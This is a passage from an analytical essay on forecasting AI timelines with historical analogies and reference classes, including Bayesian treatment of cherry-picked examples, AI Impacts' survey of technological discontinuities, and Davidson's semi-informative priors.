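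People also may not encounter trends at random moments. They tend to hear about a fad near its peak, and few people wrote about the growth of language models in 2019. If essays about AI progress appear mostly in the later part of the trend, Lindy's law will overestimate how much longer the trend will last.

By 1965, aircraft speeds had been rising for 59 years, counting from 1906, so the rule would have given only a 3% chance of the growth ending within two years. In fact, the growth had just about ended. This is one case, chosen because the growth stopped, so it can't show that the rule fails more often than it should. It does show that knowing the cause helps, because someone who knew the temperature limit and could see that nobody had ordered a faster aircraft would have put the chance much higher.

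METR's reviewers had some knowledge of this kind about Anthropic. They saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months. However, their view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review, and they had little confidence in the conclusion. Lindy's law, with Alexander's starting date, gives only about a one-in-eight chance that the trend ends within a year. The review is a reason to put the chance somewhat lower for 2027, but not for later years.

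## One chosen case or many counted cases

The history of technology is long enough to contain a precedent for almost any forecast. Someone who expects AI to stall can cite the aircraft speed record, and someone who expects it to keep improving can cite solar power, whose growth official forecasters kept underestimating. Both examples are accurate, but each person could have found a supporting example regardless of what AI is about to do.

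Brooks says his estimates of the time until human-level AI are usually ten or twenty times as long as those of the next most pessimistic person surveyed. He chose his flight analogy to fit beliefs he already held, so the fit is not further evidence for them.

### What a chosen example adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a forecast:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AI is about to stall ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't).

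Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence changes nothing.

A forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of stalling by 2030, which is odds of 3 to 7. She then reads an essay that compares AI with a technology that stalled after a fast start. Many technologies have done this, so she thinks the writer had a 99% chance of finding one if AI will stall by 2030 and 98% if it won't. Dividing 99 by 98 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. Multiplying her odds by that ratio raises her forecast from 30% to 30.2%.

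An analogy is stronger evidence only if it could have come out the other way. Suppose she first writes down the features she thinks matter, such as who pays and whether the product earns money. A colleague who doesn't know her opinion picks the past technology that matches them best, and only then does she look up what happened to it. She thinks a technology picked this way had a 60% chance of having stalled if AI is about to stall, and a 30% chance if it isn't. It did stall, so the likelihood ratio is 2, and her probability that AI is about to stall rises from 30% to 46%. If the features had no bearing on stalling, the two chances would be equal and even this procedure wouldn't change her estimate.

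The evidence weakens quickly if the colleague can look through several equally good matches and report only one that stalled. With n independent matches to choose from, the chance that at least one stalled is 1 − 0.4ⁿ if AI is about to stall and 1 − 0.7ⁿ if it isn't.

| Cases to choose from | Chance of finding one that stalled, if AI is about to stall | The same, if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Forecaster's new probability |
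|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 46% |
| 3 | 94% | 66% | 1.4 | 38% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% | 1.2 | 34% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 97% | 1.03 | 31% |

If the colleague reports all ten cases instead, and six of them stalled, the likelihood ratio is 2⁶ × (0.4/0.7)⁴, or about 6.8, and the forecaster's 30% becomes 75%. A single example that the colleague picked from the same ten cases would be almost no evidence. Real cases are rarely independent, so a real count would be weaker evidence than this one. Still, readers of an essay with a single striking example usually can't tell how many other cases the writer passed over.

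### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure that leaves less room for choosing a convenient case. Experts list situations that resemble the one they want to forecast, rate how similar each is, and match each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of the new situation. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers, normally by taking the outcome each expert matched to their top-rated analogy.

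For example, an expert might have to say whether AI spending will be higher or lower in 2030 than today. She lists Apollo, gives it 3 out of 10 for similarity and notes that spending fell. She gives electrification 7 out of 10 and notes that spending rose. The administrator records "higher", even if the expert had a hunch that spending would fall.

Green and Armstrong used the procedure to predict the decisions people made in eight conflict situations. Experts who relied on unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together did not improve accuracy.

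These percentages imply likelihood ratios if we assume that mistaken forecasts are spread evenly over the wrong outcomes. With four possible outcomes, a method that is right 46% of the time predicts each wrong one 18% of the time. Its forecast should therefore multiply the odds of the predicted outcome, against any one alternative, by 46/18, or about 2.6. The figure is 1.4 for unaided judgement and 4.5 for the best-placed experts. So a careful analogy is useful evidence in this setting, though experts who followed the procedure were still wrong more often than right. The best-placed experts' 60% accuracy may also be partly due to the experts themselves, since people who know a field well enough to supply two analogies may forecast better by any method.

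In these conflict forecasts, experts chose from a short list of possible decisions, whereas an AGI forecaster has to spread probability over decades. Nobody has direct experience of a technology that reached human-level intelligence, so no AGI expert can belong to the group that scored 60%. Researchers could also check the conflict forecasts against what happened, while Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

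The results probably carry over better to narrower questions about AI that depend on a few people's decisions, such as whether a government will enforce a pause or a company will cancel its data centres. Decisions of this kind ended Apollo. Even for these questions, the procedure doesn't fully remove the selection problem, because experts usually know how their analogies turned out when they rate them for similarity.

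### How often technologies jump

Counting many cases requires a rule for which cases qualify. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies to get a base rate for a sudden jump in AI. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, it should now be at 610. If a new invention takes it to 800, the extra 190 units equal 95 years of progress at the old rate.

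AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it. In 38 trends, the group found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

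Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin

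Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. That share is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts collected trends that it thought might contain jumps. It searched for candidates itself and asked other people for more, and Discover reports that it offered $50 to $500 for an example. AI Impacts therefore treats its count as a loose upper bound. It may also have missed some jumps because it examined some trends over only a short period, but this bias is smaller.

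The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of technology. Four of the ten events set records for crossing the same ocean. The first telegraph cable counts as a jump of about 2,000 years of progress for a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons count as a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

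How far ahead of its time an invention appears also depends on the assumed growth curve. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if growth had been hyperbolic. The hyperbolic curve implied infinitely large ships soon afterwards, much as Stine's curve implied infinite speed. In fact, by many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

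On average, a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, any particular measure of AI has a 1% chance of such a jump in the next decade. With 50 independent measures, the chance of at least one jump would be 39%, so a jump in one of them would not be very surprising. But the average includes long periods of ancient history in which hardly anything changed. Large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress.

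Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump equal to ten years of progress. This is weak evidence that AI progresses smoothly, partly because a fast trend can hardly produce a jump that large. When time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, so a new model would have to improve the horizon about a billionfold to qualify. Even a thousandfold improvement overnight would count as only about three years. The image-recognition data also covered just three years of a competition.

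Fifteen of the survey's 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but warns that this was a quick observation that someone should check. The survey is not direct evidence of when AGI will arrive or whether progress will stall.

### Counting the years without AGI

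In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) uses past cases to estimate when AGI will be built. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year she learns only how many people and how much computing power went into the field, and whether anyone has built AGI. He asks what probability she should give to AGI by 2036.

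The simplest answer uses a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the Sun will rise tomorrow. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). By 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it would also have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, which nobody should have believed about such an ambitious project.

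Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

1 / (N + n/v),

where v describes how firmly the forecaster holds her first estimate. If she starts at 1 in 100 and sees 50 failures, her estimate falls to 1 in 600 when v is 0.1, to 1 in 150 when v is 1, and only to 1 in 105 when v is 10. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

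His central first-year chance is 1 in 300. With v = 1, the yearly chance after 64 failures is 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance of getting through the next 16 years without AGI is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI by 2036 is what remains, 16/379, or 4.2%. The 64 years of failure make little difference here, since someone who began at 1 in 300 never expected quick success.

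Davidson chose the first-year chance by looking at four reference classes, sets of past cases that might resemble AGI. The last column below uses the same calculation for each class.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 4.2% to 12% |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100 | below 8.9% |
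| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | below 7.7% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | 6.4% |

He considers all four arguments fairly weak. The first class seems most relevant to him, but he drew it from 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and had to adjust for the failures that such a list omits. He thinks mathematical conjectures, which have the best data, are the least relevant to AGI. The third class contains perhaps two events.

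His headline figure of about 8% comes from also counting effort in other ways. If each fixed percentage increase in total research work counts as a try, the central estimate is 8%, and if each increase in the computing power used to train the largest systems does, it is 15%. These versions give higher figures because Davidson expected research and computing to grow quickly, which would pack many tries into a few years. He gives each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and leaves 10% for AGI being impossible. A rough average is

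0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% = 8.1%.

The full calculation also adjusts the weights for the failures so far and allows some chance that serious work began only in 2000. With other inputs he finds plausible, the result ranges from 1% to 18%.

### What the count leaves out

Davidson acknowledges that his method excludes evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In the calendar-year version, if 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, and the chance of AGI by 2036 will be 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2% at the end of 2020. Most of the fall is because ten years remain instead of sixteen, but the yearly chance has also fallen, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The calculation counts the years from 2021 to 2026 only as six more failures, although AI systems went from having trouble with school mathematics to solving research problems in that time.

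In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By late 2026, however, it may make them too low. The versions that count researchers and computing power would respond to the growth in spending, but they also leave out what the spending has achieved.

A forecaster can still start from the 2.6%. If she thinks the results of 2026 were ten times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that doesn't, the odds rise from 10:369 to 100:369, and the probability rises to 21%. The factor of ten is her own judgement, and it now affects the probability more than the choice among Davidson's four reference classes does.

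A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, argues that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning and no sensible probability. Davidson answers a similar worry by saying that the method needs only a reasonable spread of probability over the total effort required, even if AI research isn't a literal series of tries. Another commenter, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, points out that the same estimate should apply to mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson included his second reference class to guard against this problem. If ten such technologies each had a yearly chance of 1 in 300, one would succeed about every 30 years, which is believable. At 1 in 50, one would succeed about every five years, which looks too fast.

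### Which class does AI belong to?

Much of the disagreement about AI's future can be restated as a disagreement over its reference class. For example, the dispute over how quickly AI will change the economy is partly about whether AI belongs in the same class as electricity, since AI, unlike electricity, may be able to help install itself. Sarma and colleagues doubt that present adoption figures can resolve this, because both sides would expect fast uptake with little economic effect at this stage.

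Economists sometimes put AI in a class of research fields instead. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. A field in that class has to double its effort every 13 years to keep improving at the same rate. AI spending has been growing much faster than that, but it can't do so indefinitely.

Fisher and Severini claim that such disputes are mainly about the history of technology, and one of their examples is the long argument between Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis. Much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book came from Modis, so they were largely looking at the same history. Kurzweil saw an exponential in it, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replied that they disagreed only about when the curve would level off.

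Modis's own record shows that S-curves can mislead too. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of people, but Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92% and still rising. Modis had described the forecast as notional. Internet use at least has a known maximum (100%), unlike AI ability.

Their study interprets the arguments of prominent writers and is not a survey, so it can't show how many AI researchers hold their views for historical reasons. It also covers the debate only up to January 2025. Far more direct evidence about AI has appeared since then, and people disagree about what it shows, including whether success on problems with checkable answers will extend to research that calls for judgement.

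Trying several reference classes and reporting how far the answer moves is more informative than refusing to use any. In Davidson's table, the point estimates run from about 4% to 12%, so the choice of class matters, but none of the four supports near-certainty in either direction. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that nobody has past experience of developing AGI, and that anyone can reach any conclusion from history by choosing the right technology. The second point restates the selection problem and is a good objection to single examples. But a forecaster who ignores other technologies and extends AI's own trend still relies on a reference class, the recent history of AI, and has to choose where it starts.

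### Analogies as sources of mechanisms and objections

A single case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, however the arguer found it. Nuclear weapons, for example, are a counterexample to the claim that technology always improves gradually. Weight for weight, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. This doesn't make a jump in AI likely, but an argument against one can't use "progress is always gradual" as a premise.

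A past case can also reveal a mechanism to look for in AI. Grace finds one in the transatlantic flight of 1919, where gradual progress in speed and range produced a sudden jump in a measure that required both. Aircraft speeds had been rising steadily for years, but no aeroplane could hold the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then aeroplanes were much faster than ships, so the record jumped to about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

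The ballistic missile of 1957 followed the same pattern. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start at roughly 7,000 knots or more to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, so anyone following both trends could have predicted that the record speed for delivering a weapon across the ocean would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

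AI could have a similar threshold in reliability. Suppose an AI system works ten times as fast as a person on projects with 100 steps, all of which must go right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes only 0.6% of the projects, so its speed is of little use. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. With steady improvement in reliability, the time needed to complete a project could therefore fall tenfold within a few model releases, even if the system worked no faster than before. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which would lower the threshold. The 1919 flight gives researchers a reason to track reliability per step as well as average scores, though it can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to behave like this.

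History can supply objections in the same way. In 1957 physicists developed a theory of superconductors that people took to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. Thirty years later, researchers found a ceramic that superconducts above 90 kelvin. So when someone proposes a theoretical limit on language models, it is worth asking whether the limit would apply to every AI system, as the speed of light applies to every vehicle, or only to the kind the theory describes.

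Planners can use analogies without agreeing on probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to organise scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for an attack they consider unlikely. They also suggest choosing in advance the signs that would call for a new plan, such as an AI system completing weeks-long software projects on its own, or AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Apollo could supply another scenario, a sudden loss of funding, with cancelled data centre orders as the sign.
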